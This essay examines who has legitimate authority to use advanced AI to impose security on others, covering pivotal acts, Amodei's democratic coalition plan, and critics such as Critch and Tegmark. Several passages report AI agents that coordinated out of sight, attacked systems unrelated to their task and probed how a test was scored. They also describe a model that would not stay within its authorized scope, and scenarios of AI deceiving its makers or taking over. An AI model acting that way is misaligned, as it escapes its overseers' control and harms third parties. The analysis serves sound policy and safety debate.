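# Who May Authorize the Use of Advanced AI to Impose Security on the World

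## What a stabilizing deployment is and what legitimacy means

Advanced AI may make catastrophes easier to cause, whether through attacks on computer networks, new weapons or AI systems that slip out of human control. In several plans for getting through this danger, one company, alliance or institution would use a powerful AI system to protect everybody, including people who never agreed to it. Who has the right to do that is partly a question of AI policy and partly the old question in political philosophy of what entitles anyone to decide for others.

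Suppose a company has built an AI system that can find the exploitable flaws in most of the world's software and write repairs for them. With slightly different instructions, the system could enter the machines running the flawed software and install the repairs, or shut the machines down so that no attacker can use them. The company believes that within a year many other people will have an equally capable system, and that some of them will use it to attack hospitals, banks and power grids. No government has asked the company to act, and the machines' owners do not know it is considering doing so. The company could share its tool, secretly enter other people's machines to repair them or shut them down, or do nothing.

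Either of the first two courses would be a stabilizing deployment, meaning a use of advanced AI that is intended to make the world durably safer from catastrophe and that affects people outside the group deploying it. Those outside effects raise the question of whether the group has the right to act, which doesn't arise when a company repairs its own servers without anyone's permission.

Authorization is advance permission from a person or body entitled to give it. A deployment is unilateral, however many actors take part, when it goes ahead without authorization from those on whom it is imposed or from a body entitled to speak for them. Thirty governments that agree among themselves and then act on a thirty-first without such authorization are acting unilaterally toward it.

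### How much a deployment imposes

Stabilizing deployments differ a good deal in how far outsiders can refuse them, and that gives a rough order.

Sharing protective tools imposes the least on others. OpenAI's Daybreak program, for example, offers AI for finding and fixing software flaws, and the people who run the scans choose which changes to apply. By June 2026 its scanner had checked 30,000 codebases, and OpenAI's automated checks counted more than 500,000 findings as fixed, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026). But someone still has to choose who gets protection first. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI promises advanced tools to "trusted defenders everywhere", and OpenAI decides whom to approve. When the startup Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in the programming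 language Java, it worked with the agencies of five English-speaking governments and with large vendors such as Google and Microsoft to warn defenders, as Volz and Freedman report in *AI helps find major security bug in Java*. Organizations without those connections, such as a bank in Jakarta, presumably heard later.

Changing other people's systems is a larger step, even when the repair is identical. The owner loses the choice and has to deal with the damage if the repair breaks something. Mistakes would not be rare. *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI's account of a program that helps volunteers maintain open-source software, acknowledges that the best models produce many false positives. Engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits therefore reviewed every issue by hand before it went to a maintainer, and maintainers decided which patches to deploy. A company that repaired millions of machines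 without their owners' permission would have neither check unless it built one itself, and its AI would have to break in as an attacker does.

Restricting inputs such as chips does not touch other people's machines, but it denies them what they need to build or run AI. Outsiders cannot refuse the restriction and can only look for another supplier. Export controls are old and need no AI, but they become part of a stabilizing deployment when AI does the tracing and enforcing, or when they protect a lead in AI that the restricting state means to use for security. Restricting access to finished models can work the same way. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* recounts how, on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off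 for everyone. The government lifted the restriction some weeks later, but by then European officials had seen how quickly a US decision could affect them.

Stopping other AI projects by sabotage, threat or force goes further, because it overrides another company's or state's decision about its own work. The best-known version is the pivotal act, a single action, usually taken with powerful AI, that removes most of the danger from later AI projects.

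Holding a lasting military lead comes last in the order because everyone else has to live under it indefinitely, even if its holder never fires a shot. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of anyone's capacity for arbitrary interference, whether or not that capacity is used. In *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, Rost (2026) infers from this that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions. The same reasoning applies to a well-meaning alliance with weapons nobody else can counter.

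Scale can change this order. A chip embargo that cripples a poor country's economy may be more serious than the quiet sabotage of one laboratory. The kinds also overlap in practice, since chip controls help preserve a lead and a lead makes it possible to stop other projects.

### Legitimacy, legality and justification

Bagg and Knight (2014), in *Legitimacy*, frame the general question as why anyone may tell anyone else what to do. Legitimacy here means the moral right to impose a decision on others. Philosophers developed the idea mainly for states, but the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* also applies it to international agencies and local municipalities, because they too exercise power by issuing directives. A company that decides what will run on other people's computers exercises much the same sort of power.

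Perceived legitimacy, by contrast, is people's belief that the right exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes the sociologist Max Weber's influential account, in which a regime is legitimate if its participants have a certain faith in it. Weber cared about this faith because he thought it made behavior more stable than self-interest or habit did, and anyone who wants a deployment to last has the same reason to care. But people's belief can rest on propaganda or a mistake about who decided what, in which case the ruler gains their cooperation without gaining the right.

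Being legal does not make a deployment legitimate either. In the opinion essay *Who May Command?*, Nguyen (2026) points out that sophisticated autocracies have constitutions, courts and statutes and follow them scrupulously. The gap between legality and legitimacy is wider between countries, because a parliament can legalize an act under its own law that affects people abroad who have no vote in its elections.

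Legitimacy is hardest to separate from being justified all things considered, meaning that the balance of moral reasons favors the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Simmons argues that a state may be justified because having it is morally better than having none, yet lack legitimacy because its citizens never actually consented to it. David Estlund makes a related point, which Rost takes up, that knowing best does not make an expert the boss. Some philosophers reject the separation. Allen Buchanan holds that an entity has political legitimacy exactly when it is morally justified in wielding political power. Even his definition leaves open what that justification requires, including whether it requires permission. Procedural legitimacy depends on how and by whom a decision was made, while outcome legitimacy depends on its results.

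An invented case shows how all four differ. A town's waterworks run on flawed software, and a security company in another country has an AI that can enter the system and repair it. A law in the company's country allows licensed firms to repair dangerous systems anywhere, while the town's country has no law on the subject. One night the company learns that an attack is hours away. It calls the town, gets no answer, and enters the system to fix the flaw.

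The repair was legal, and it was very probably justified, because the town would likely have lost its water otherwise. Yet the company had no right to decide for the town. The parliament that licensed the company answers to other voters, and the town's engineers would not wrong the company by removing the patch the next morning. The repair also lacked perceived legitimacy, because the townspeople read about it in the newspaper and called it a break-in.

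Now suppose no attack was coming, and the town's elected council debated the company's offer for a month and voted to accept it. The repair is still legal, and now it is also legitimate. It may be a mistake, though, if the flaw was harmless and the patch stops the pumps for a day. Townspeople who missed the news of the vote may still call it a break-in.

### What authorization adds

The value of permission becomes clear when people disagree about the facts. In the first version of the story, it looks like a formality because any sensible council would have said yes. Now suppose the company's engineers think an attack is hours away, while the council's own adviser thinks they have misread a routine scan. A rule that tells everyone to act whenever action is justified doesn't help, because each side will apply it to its own reading of the evidence, and the side that is wrong will feel just as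 sure. Authorization settles beforehand whose reading counts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joseph Raz holds that a legitimate authority's directive replaces some of the reasons people would otherwise weigh for themselves. The council can still be slow, badly advised or wrong, but the company no longer gets to decide by default just because it can get into the waterworks.

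Real systems already raise disagreements of this kind. On December 1, 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports that two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, by routes nobody had deliberately planted. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no human defenders were on watch, and that an error in the network's router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization,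 though he expected models that anyone can download to reach comparable skill during 2027. A developer could cite AISI's remark for acting now and Haigh's caution for waiting. AI is also getting better at repairing flaws. On November 5 OpenAI released *GPT-6 Cyber*, a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* gives OpenAI's own count, which is that the model helped to write working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI sent 304 critical findings to the maintainers with proposed patches and let only selected customers use the model, as Anthropic had done in April with Claude Mythos Preview. The company in the opening example is therefore plausible, although OpenAI has chosen the mildest course open to it.

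### Four answers and where they part

One answer is that a single developer may act alone if only it can prevent a catastrophe in time. A second gives the task to a coalition of democracies, which would gain a lead in AI, use it for security and draw other states in. A third would build up protection from purely defensive tools, which its supporters say need no mandate because nobody has to accept them. A fourth reserves the decision for an international body, on the ground that both the danger and the remedy affect everyone. A stricter position would leave nobody entitled to act for now. Rost notes that prominent researchers regard even building superintelligence as an impermissible imposition without the explicit consent of humanity as a whole.

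People who hold these views disagree about several things at once:

- where defense turns into imposition, for instance when a patch arrives that the owner never asked for;
- whether a good result can stand in for permission, and who gets to judge the result;
- whether everyone with interests at stake must have a say, or only those whom the decision binds or coerces;
- what the states left outside a coalition may fairly object to, including states whose own governments nobody elected;
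- how much an emergency excuses, and for how long;
- what earlier unilateral security actions achieved, and at what price to the people on the receiving end;
- whether waiting for permission is itself dangerous, because others may use the same capabilities first.

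## The view that a single developer may act

The case for letting one developer act alone comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. It depends on the idea of a pivotal act, which he and his colleagues defined strictly. *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, to which Yudkowsky was the main contributor, reserves the term for actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Researchers at first also used "pivotal" for catastrophes, but since late 2021 they have used it only for good events that settle the outcome or make a good one far more likely.

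Under that definition, curing cancer would not be a pivotal act, because dangerous AI projects would continue. Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. A card that raised the share of aces that are red from 10 percent to 90 percent would be pivotal, while one that raised it from 50 percent to 51 percent would be welcome but not pivotal. The entry's candidates include making some humans far more intelligent, using a limited AI to run simulated human researchers at high speed, and preventing hostile superintelligences from arising. The last raises the question of authority most sharply, because it would probably mean stopping other people's projects.

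### From danger to permission

Yudkowsky's argument, as he made it in 2022, comes down to this:

1. An AI system far more capable than people, and not reliably under anyone's control, could kill everyone.
2. A developer that builds a safe system does not thereby stop others from building unsafe ones.
3. Governments will not stop them in time.
4. Therefore whoever first has an AI that can safely stop them should use it to do so.

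Yudkowsky thinks engineers cannot learn to make advanced AI safe by watching it fail, as they usually do with machines, because methods of control tried only on weak systems must work the first time on a system strong enough to kill everyone. He would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. That standard makes sense if the alternative is near-certain extinction, as he expects. But a developer that met it could still be exposing humanity to almost even odds of more than a billion deaths, and hardly anyone would have had a say.

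The claim that one safe project is not enough rests on how fast the technology spreads. Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. If the leaders all hold back, they gain time, but chips and algorithms keep improving and weaker groups eventually catch up. Building an AI too weak to do damage would not help, he argues, because it could not stop anyone else. He concludes that there are no "weak" pivotal acts, because any AI able to prevent every other project from succeeding is also powerful enough to be dangerous.

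In the debate that followed, the researcher John Wentworth compared regulating AI to regulating research that deliberately makes viruses more dangerous to study them. Governments had heard plenty of ideas for regulating this research and had seen what it could produce, but the world still had not banned it. He expected AI to be harder to regulate, since its dangers are less obvious and there is far more money in it. Whether a lone developer would do better than governments is a separate dispute.

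Even if all of this is true, it shows only that somebody ought to stop the unsafe projects. Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, addresses who should do it in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to steer the arrival of advanced AI. Since none exists, he writes, "it falls to whoever happens to find themselves at ground zero" to prevent the catastrophe. On this reasoning, the developer is like a passerby who pulls a drowning child from a pond without first looking for the parents. Nobody thinks the passerby needs authorization, because the child is visibly drowning and the rescue endangers no one else. A pivotal act, however, would risk the lives of billions of people, many of whom would deny that there is an emergency. If Soares has the facts right, the act may well be justified, but the developer would still lack the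 right to decide for everyone else, just as the security company in the waterworks story had no right to decide for the town.

People also cannot authorize a pivotal act in advance if its planners will not tell them what it is. Yudkowsky says that every pivotal act he knows of is outside the range of options that mainstream politics will discuss. He uses a stand-in, destroying AI hardware everywhere, to convey roughly how much power a real one would need, and says he does not advocate it.

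MIRI now campaigns instead for a global halt to frontier AI development. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) says that since changing strategy in 2024, the institute has worked to tell policymakers and the public that this halt is needed. It has also published an op-ed urging the US government to lead the coordination of the halt. MIRI is therefore asking governments for action that the older argument assumed they would not take.

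### Handing the decision back

Soares considers it morally imperative that no small group, including a developer that has saved the world, directly decide how the future goes. He applies this to corporations, governments and nations. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morals in place for the next 2,000 years. He therefore thinks a developer should stabilize the situation, so that nobody is about to destroy the world with AI, and then pass the larger choices to some process that leaves room for moral progress.

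Soares expects this to go well for several reasons. Once the danger has passed, humanity can take its time, and scientists have a good record on hard problems when they aren't rushed. Safety researchers have already thought a lot about how to hand the decision on. People able to build a controllable AI would have to be unusually competent and sane, and Soares thinks such people are also more likely to give up power. He adds that most people, on reflection, would do worse by their own standards if they froze their present morals.

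Most of this concerns the character of the people in charge, which outsiders have little way to check. Soares' evidence is the attitudes of researchers he knows, none of whom held such power when he formed his opinion of them. Their successors might think differently. The developer would also decide when the emergency was over, and it could always find a reason to wait, since someone could start another dangerous project. Soares does not say to whom the developer would then hand the decision. If it were the world's existing governments, the developer would be handing it to the institutions whose failure was its reason for acting.

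Some sympathizers would have the developer bind itself publicly beforehand to make its promise to hand over power more believable. It would commit to obeying international law except where breaking it was strictly necessary to avert a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war, and to compensating economies that it disrupted. People would at least know what to expect, although the developer would still judge for itself when the exception applied. A stronger promise would name the recipient and the date, and would give an outside party the means to enforce both. But a party strong enough to make the developer surrender its power afterward would probably be strong enough to forbid the act in the first place. The developer would then need that party's permission, or at least its acquiescence, so making the handover more credible would also make the act less unilateral. Largely for this reason,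 one reader who replied to Soares prefers an agreement before deployment, calling it the least bad response.

### Critch's reply

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who shares much of Yudkowsky's alarm, responded to the argument in two posts in 2022. He first discussed how intending to shut down everyone else's projects affects an institution, even if it never gets the chance to do so.

Critch predicted that employees who expect to act against the rest of the world would first come to distrust the institutions around them, and that those institutions would stop cooperating. Relations inside the organization would then suffer. A small group might sustain a feeling of "us against the world", but as it grew, people would leave, new hires would disagree with the official story, and colleagues would begin to suspect one another of planning to defect. If the group did obtain a powerful technology,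 its members would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut them down or prepare a defense. Critch thinks this would lead them into rash acts that make catastrophe more likely. His *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) also warns chief executives that staff willing to violate other companies' property for the greater good may one day walk out with a copy of the AI and use it against their employer.

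These predictions describe organizations that nobody has observed, since no successful developer had openly declared such a plan when Critch wrote. They are still plausible, and the danger to outsiders would start long before any act. A rival that learns of the plan has reason to fear for its property and perhaps its employees' safety, so it will hurry and take more risks. Wentworth objected that Critch had listed the drawbacks of planning to act alone without comparing them with those of relying on governments. Critch replied that Wentworth was judging the act while ignoring the effects of years spent preparing for it.

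Critch also denies that the conclusion follows from the premises. He accepts that uncontrolled AI could cause extinction, and that an unsafe project will probably appear if "the world" allows other projects to continue. He says Yudkowsky's supporters tend to refer instead to what the leading group allows. The difference matters because the world includes people other than the developer. Long before a company can stop every other project, it will probably have built something alarming that it can show to neutral and influential outsiders. They may then help to bring in regulation, in which case the company need not supply all the force or make all the judgments. Wentworth's example of virus research counts against this hope, but doubts about regulators don't show that a company must stop the other projects itself.

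Critch thinks humanity should develop ways of disabling dangerous AI hardware in an emergency, preferably ones that do less damage than bombs, but he objects to AI developers planning to build and use them. An AI that invades other people's property on its makers' behalf is frightening even when it works as intended, and it might be deceiving its makers. The developer would also be a competitor of the companies it shut down.

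Critch proposes replacing pivotal acts with "pivotal processes", in which many institutions bring about the same result piece by piece. His example is an "AI immune system" that combines far more secure computer networks with devices that could physically disable equipment running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed it and installed the parts in their own jurisdictions. Critch concedes that the coordination would be very hard and does not promise that it will succeed.

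Yudkowsky replied scathingly in the comments, asking who would run the "global dictatorship" behind the devices, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused to submit. He said he had talked about destroying hardware to be frank about how frightening these things are, whereas Critch's version sounded milder because Critch had left it vague. Another reader wondered what the system would do if it were in the United States and detected a rogue AI in China.

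Yudkowsky is right that spreading coercion among many institutions doesn't remove it, but the process would change who had given permission. A government that installs shutdown devices in its own country has at least some claim to decide for the people there, while a foreign company has none. This difference almost disappears for a country that refuses to take part and has its computers disabled anyway.

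### An act that has to last

Readers of Critch's earlier post raised a further objection. If a developer destroyed every AI chip in the world, governments everywhere would treat it as an enemy, and manufacturers would start rebuilding. To keep the danger from returning, the developer would have to become a world government, either by holding off the world's armed forces and monitoring factories and data centers for years, or by taking over governments or persuading them to cooperate.

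Defenders of pivotal acts answered that an act need not provoke anyone, since an AI might, for instance, change people's minds through propaganda. But a company that used AI to steer every government's opinions would be ruling less visibly, and the people it ruled would find it harder to object. Arbital lists a unified world government with a powerful regime for monitoring dangerous technologies as a borderline case of a pivotal act, so even that much control might not qualify.

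If the objection holds, the developer would need permission for years of surveillance and enforcement to keep every later project in check, rather than for one brief act. People normally expect someone who governs them for years to answer to courts or voters, and a company's engineers answer to neither. Soares' handover would then be the transfer of a working government, with many opportunities for delay. Pivotal acts also appealed to Yudkowsky partly because a limited AI might perform one without sharing all of humanity's values. The critics respond that an AI that could safely run the world for years might be no easier to build than one that did share them.

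### Whether the AI would stay within its instructions

Much of the argument depends on the word "safely", and Yudkowsky never claimed that developers had met that condition. In 2022 he thought they were not on course to control such a system. He also argued that people could not check its plan beforehand, because the plan would depend on things only the AI had worked out. A developer that carried out a pivotal act would be asking the world to trust a plan that its own engineers could not fully verify.

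Events in 2026 gave more reason for doubt. In July, a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to the task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and that some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

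Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, so he isn't a neutral witness, but he acknowledges similar, less severe incidents at his own company. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better behaved, could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. That is a forecast, and nobody was hurt in July. The July agents were also far weaker than an AI would have to be to carry out a pivotal act, and OpenAI had not prepared them for one. Their behavior is still directly relevant to the argument, because most pivotal acts under discussion would require an AI to enter or disable other people's systems and to stop exactly where its makers told it to. The attack ran from July 11 to July 13 and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents had probably been responsible.

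The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed to stay reliably within its authorized scope in internal tests. It is somewhat reassuring that the company found the fault and held the model back. But a developer that expects a rival to destroy the world in six months would find it much harder to wait than a company postponing a product, and might persuade itself that a model with the same fault was safe enough.

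### What developers say about their own authority

No leading developer openly claims the right to perform a pivotal act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as setting an example that job candidates and customers will push other companies to follow, and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He does keep some of the older reasoning, holding that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build advanced AI first and that well-directed AI will be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly. But he wants governments to set the rules, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and he had already written that society must have a say in how people use the technology.

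Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its AI models to behave, deals with seizures of power more directly. The version published in January 2026 tells Claude to refuse to help any person or group, including Anthropic, concentrate power in extreme and illegitimate ways. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power through a process widely recognized as fair, whether they remain accountable, and whether they act openly. Anthropic reasons that past power grabs needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and employees, and that AI could remove this check by replacing them.

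A secret pivotal act by one company would fail all of those tests. But the constitution is a limited safeguard against Anthropic itself, because the company wrote it and can rewrite it. It also works only if the model behaves as its makers intended, which the July incident put in doubt.

Outsiders can check some of this through embedded evaluators, who are independent specialists working inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun such work and would publish its risk assessments. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings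 but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted material.

An evaluator in that position might well notice preparations for a pivotal act and could warn the public, but it has no power to forbid the act. Experts also told Reuters that they worry about the evaluators' independence, since Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and both companies earlier sought significant control over what the reviewers could publish.

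The White House Accord on Super Intelligence applies similar checks across the industry. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team test those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The government does not appoint the auditor, and the accord prescribes no common method of testing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing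 ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

The signatories also promise that their models will not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. That covers what happened to Hugging Face, but it would not cover a pivotal act, because the developer would intend the intrusion. The promise therefore neither prohibits nor permits such an act.

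## The view that a coalition of democracies should act

Some people would give the job of policing the world to a group of elected governments because, unlike an AI company, they have a public mandate, at least at home. The main plan of this kind is the entente strategy, which Amodei described in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and has revised in four essays since. He has a commercial interest in the strategy because it would deprive his company's Chinese competitors of chips, but that does not affect whether his argument is sound.

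### The stick and the carrot

Amodei thinks AI will tend to improve human health whoever builds it. He sees no comparable reason to expect it to help democracy, since it also makes propaganda and surveillance easier. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when "powerful AI" (something like a country of geniuses in a data center) arrives, so that they can set the terms on which it enters the world.

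Under the entente strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build more capable AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use its AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick, and offer a share in AI's benefits, the carrot, to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. He compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. As more countries accepted, the holdouts would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up competing with the coalition. He calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

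The plan depends heavily on chips. Only a few companies, in places such as Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States, can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Export restrictions work better when the supplying countries act together, because a buyer refused by one may find a supplier in another. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI and puts China several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity. He expects China to develop its own chip industry eventually, whatever Americans sell it, but thinks export controls would give democracies a few years' lead, which they could use to build AI more carefully.

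But the coalition loses whatever part of its lead it uses for safety work. If it is two years ahead and devotes eighteen months to that work, it has six months left, and a general who was counting on military superiority may not think that is enough.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) gives the fullest version of the plan, which resembles an alliance with membership rules. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely and keep them from adversaries. They would defend one another with AI-run cyberdefenses, drones and shared intelligence. They would also adopt compatible safety standards, speed up one another's approval of drugs developed with AI, and coordinate economic support if AI destroyed many jobs. To join, a state would have to reject AI-powered repression and accept safeguards like those Amodei proposes for the United States, such as a ban on using fully autonomous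 weapons at home. The most closely aligned democracies would start the coalition, less aligned countries could join once they met its standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually belong. As first steps on chips, Amodei supported two American bills then pending, MATCH and OVERWATCH.

### Slowing down and talking to China

In January 2026 Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going if the democracies held back. In September he wrote that developers must slow down, because he was alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face and by AI's growing role in building its own successors.

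Amodei's new plan starts with embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He does not insist on this order. By November he described the last step as American coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he welcomed a new hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents.

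Amodei keeps much of the earlier strategy, including the aim of reaching powerful AI before authoritarian states do, and he still rejects a pause. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants stronger protection against the theft of models and against unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. But he now wants limits on speed, whereas the original strategy included building quickly.

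China's part in the plan has changed too. The 2024 plan only required the coalition to outcompete the Chinese government until that government gave in. Under a safety agreement, the coalition would be asking it to cooperate while withholding chips, and it could refuse. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run Global Times had already described the September proposal as a way to shut China out of AI governance.

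The combination can be defended. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, mostly proposes preparation at home, but it recommends extending the American lead partly because that would give the United States more leverage in negotiations. It also calls for faster work on technology that would let countries verify an agreement even if they distrust each other. But leverage is useful in a negotiation only if its holder is willing to make concessions. Amodei insists on the export controls, which rules out the concession China would probably want most.

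### Where the coalition's authority would come from

Amodei's essays imply a theory of authority, though he does not set one out. In this theory, elected governments act for people who can vote them out, and a coalition of such governments acts with the authority of its members. He says each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs, so no member would rule another. Countries outside the coalition could join by meeting its standards. If this held, everyone living under the coalition's rules would have agreed to them through a government or would have a way to do so.

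Elections authorize a government to decide only for its own population. An alliance of thirty elected governments can decide for thirty populations, but not for Kenyans, for example, if Kenya is outside the alliance. The coalition wouldn't need Kenyans' votes for everything, since countries may defend themselves and may ordinarily decline to sell their own products. That is a fairly good defense of export controls when a single country imposes them, but a weaker one when all the major suppliers refuse together, because the buyer then has nowhere else to go. Amodei also wants the coalition to do more than defend itself. He would have it contain autocracies and limit their abuse of their own people, and he would have democratic intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

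He might reply that China's government doesn't speak for the Chinese people, who, as he notes, have no voice in its actions. That is a reason to give the government's objections less weight, but it doesn't mean the people have consented. Similarly, if a landlord's friend has taken over a tenants' association, its refusal of an offer may be weak evidence of what the tenants want, but a neighbor still can't accept the offer for them.

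The promise that every nation keeps authority over its own affairs is also hard to extend to countries outside the coalition. Amodei raises, without quite adopting, the view that people cannot accept autocracy as a form of government once powerful AI exists. A member state can at least agree to conditions on how it treats its own citizens, but the coalition would be working to change how an outside autocracy governs without that state's agreement.

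#### Whether an invitation is consent

Much of the theory's appeal comes from its open invitation to join the coalition, but the value of that invitation depends on what happens to a country that declines it. Amodei writes at one point that the coalition would deny the AI supply chain to "those outside it", and at another that it would deny chips only to adversaries. Uruguay, for example, is not an adversary. If it could stay out and still buy chips, it would lose only the extra benefits of membership, and its choice would be reasonably free. If staying out meant losing access to chips it could previously buy, the coalition would be penalizing it for declining.

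Amodei wants the coalition to become more attractive to join and "less and less attractive to be outside", though in 2024 he wrote that he did not think it ethical to coerce individuals who refuse AI's benefits. States are not individuals, and they often put pressure on one another, sometimes for good reasons. Pressure might be justified here too. But a government that signs because staying out would do it too much harm has consented only weakly, and the coalition could not cite its signature as proof that the rules are fair.

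New members would also accept rules that others had written. Amodei lists the standards they must meet but does not say whether they could vote on changing those standards, or whether the coalition would decide by majority or unanimity.

#### When a member stops being democratic

Amodei lists democracies with advanced AI second among those who might use AI to seize power, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies. He thinks some democracies' safeguards against such a seizure are already eroding. He thinks democracies should use AI for national defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he would prohibit domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether.

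Somebody would have to decide when a member had broken that rule, and Amodei proposes no procedure for suspending or expelling one. The United States would be the hardest case, because a coalition could expel a small member without much loss, but little of it would remain without the country that has the leading AI companies. The other members would depend on American decisions even when relations were good. For example, a US order of June 2026 that cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models made no exception for allies.

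The magazine Current Affairs attacks the premise that democracies can be trusted with this power. It describes the United States as a country that has just invaded one sovereign state and is trying to starve another into submission. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that other countries should worry mainly about whether a state is aggressive abroad, not whether it is autocratic at home. By that test, some autocracies might deserve less suspicion than some democracies.

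Amodei answers that AI could make repression permanent, so repression matters even if the government responsible never attacks anyone else. But on this justification the coalition would be rescuing another country's citizens rather than defending its own, and it would need a better claim to authority for that than for self-defense.

### Tegmark's objection

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads a group working on AI safety, thinks the plan would not achieve its own goals. In *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024), he argues that if the West pursues an entente, China will almost certainly race as well, and both sides will cut corners on safety. They would be racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, and Tegmark expects developers to build it before they know how to control it. He calls this a "suicide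 race" because whichever side finished first, both would lose when the AI took over. He predicts that people would then live in an "eternal 1984" with a nonhuman Big Brother.

This argument depends almost entirely on AGI arriving before anyone can control it. If the leading side could control its AGI, the contest would be an ordinary arms race again. Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling such a system. He doesn't accept the excuse that a company must keep its plan secret from competitors, since a company that lost the race would still prefer its rival's AI to be under control.

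The attack on Hugging Face partly supports Tegmark, and Amodei himself now says that safety work needs time to catch up. But a coalition that used its lead to slow down would not be running quite the race Tegmark described. His objection would still apply if China's developers got close enough that the coalition felt it had to speed up again.

Tegmark instead proposes that countries go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. Each government would set safety standards for it, as governments do for drugs and aircraft. Developers could not deploy AGI until they showed, with numbers, that it was safe enough, just as manufacturers must quantify how often a jet engine fails. He thinks this could begin without a treaty because, as he wrote in a reply to readers, neither Washington nor the Chinese Communist Party has an interest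 in letting one of its companies build something that would remove it from power.

That is probably true of their interests, but leaders would have to see the danger the same way. President Trump rejected Amodei's far milder proposal in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto.

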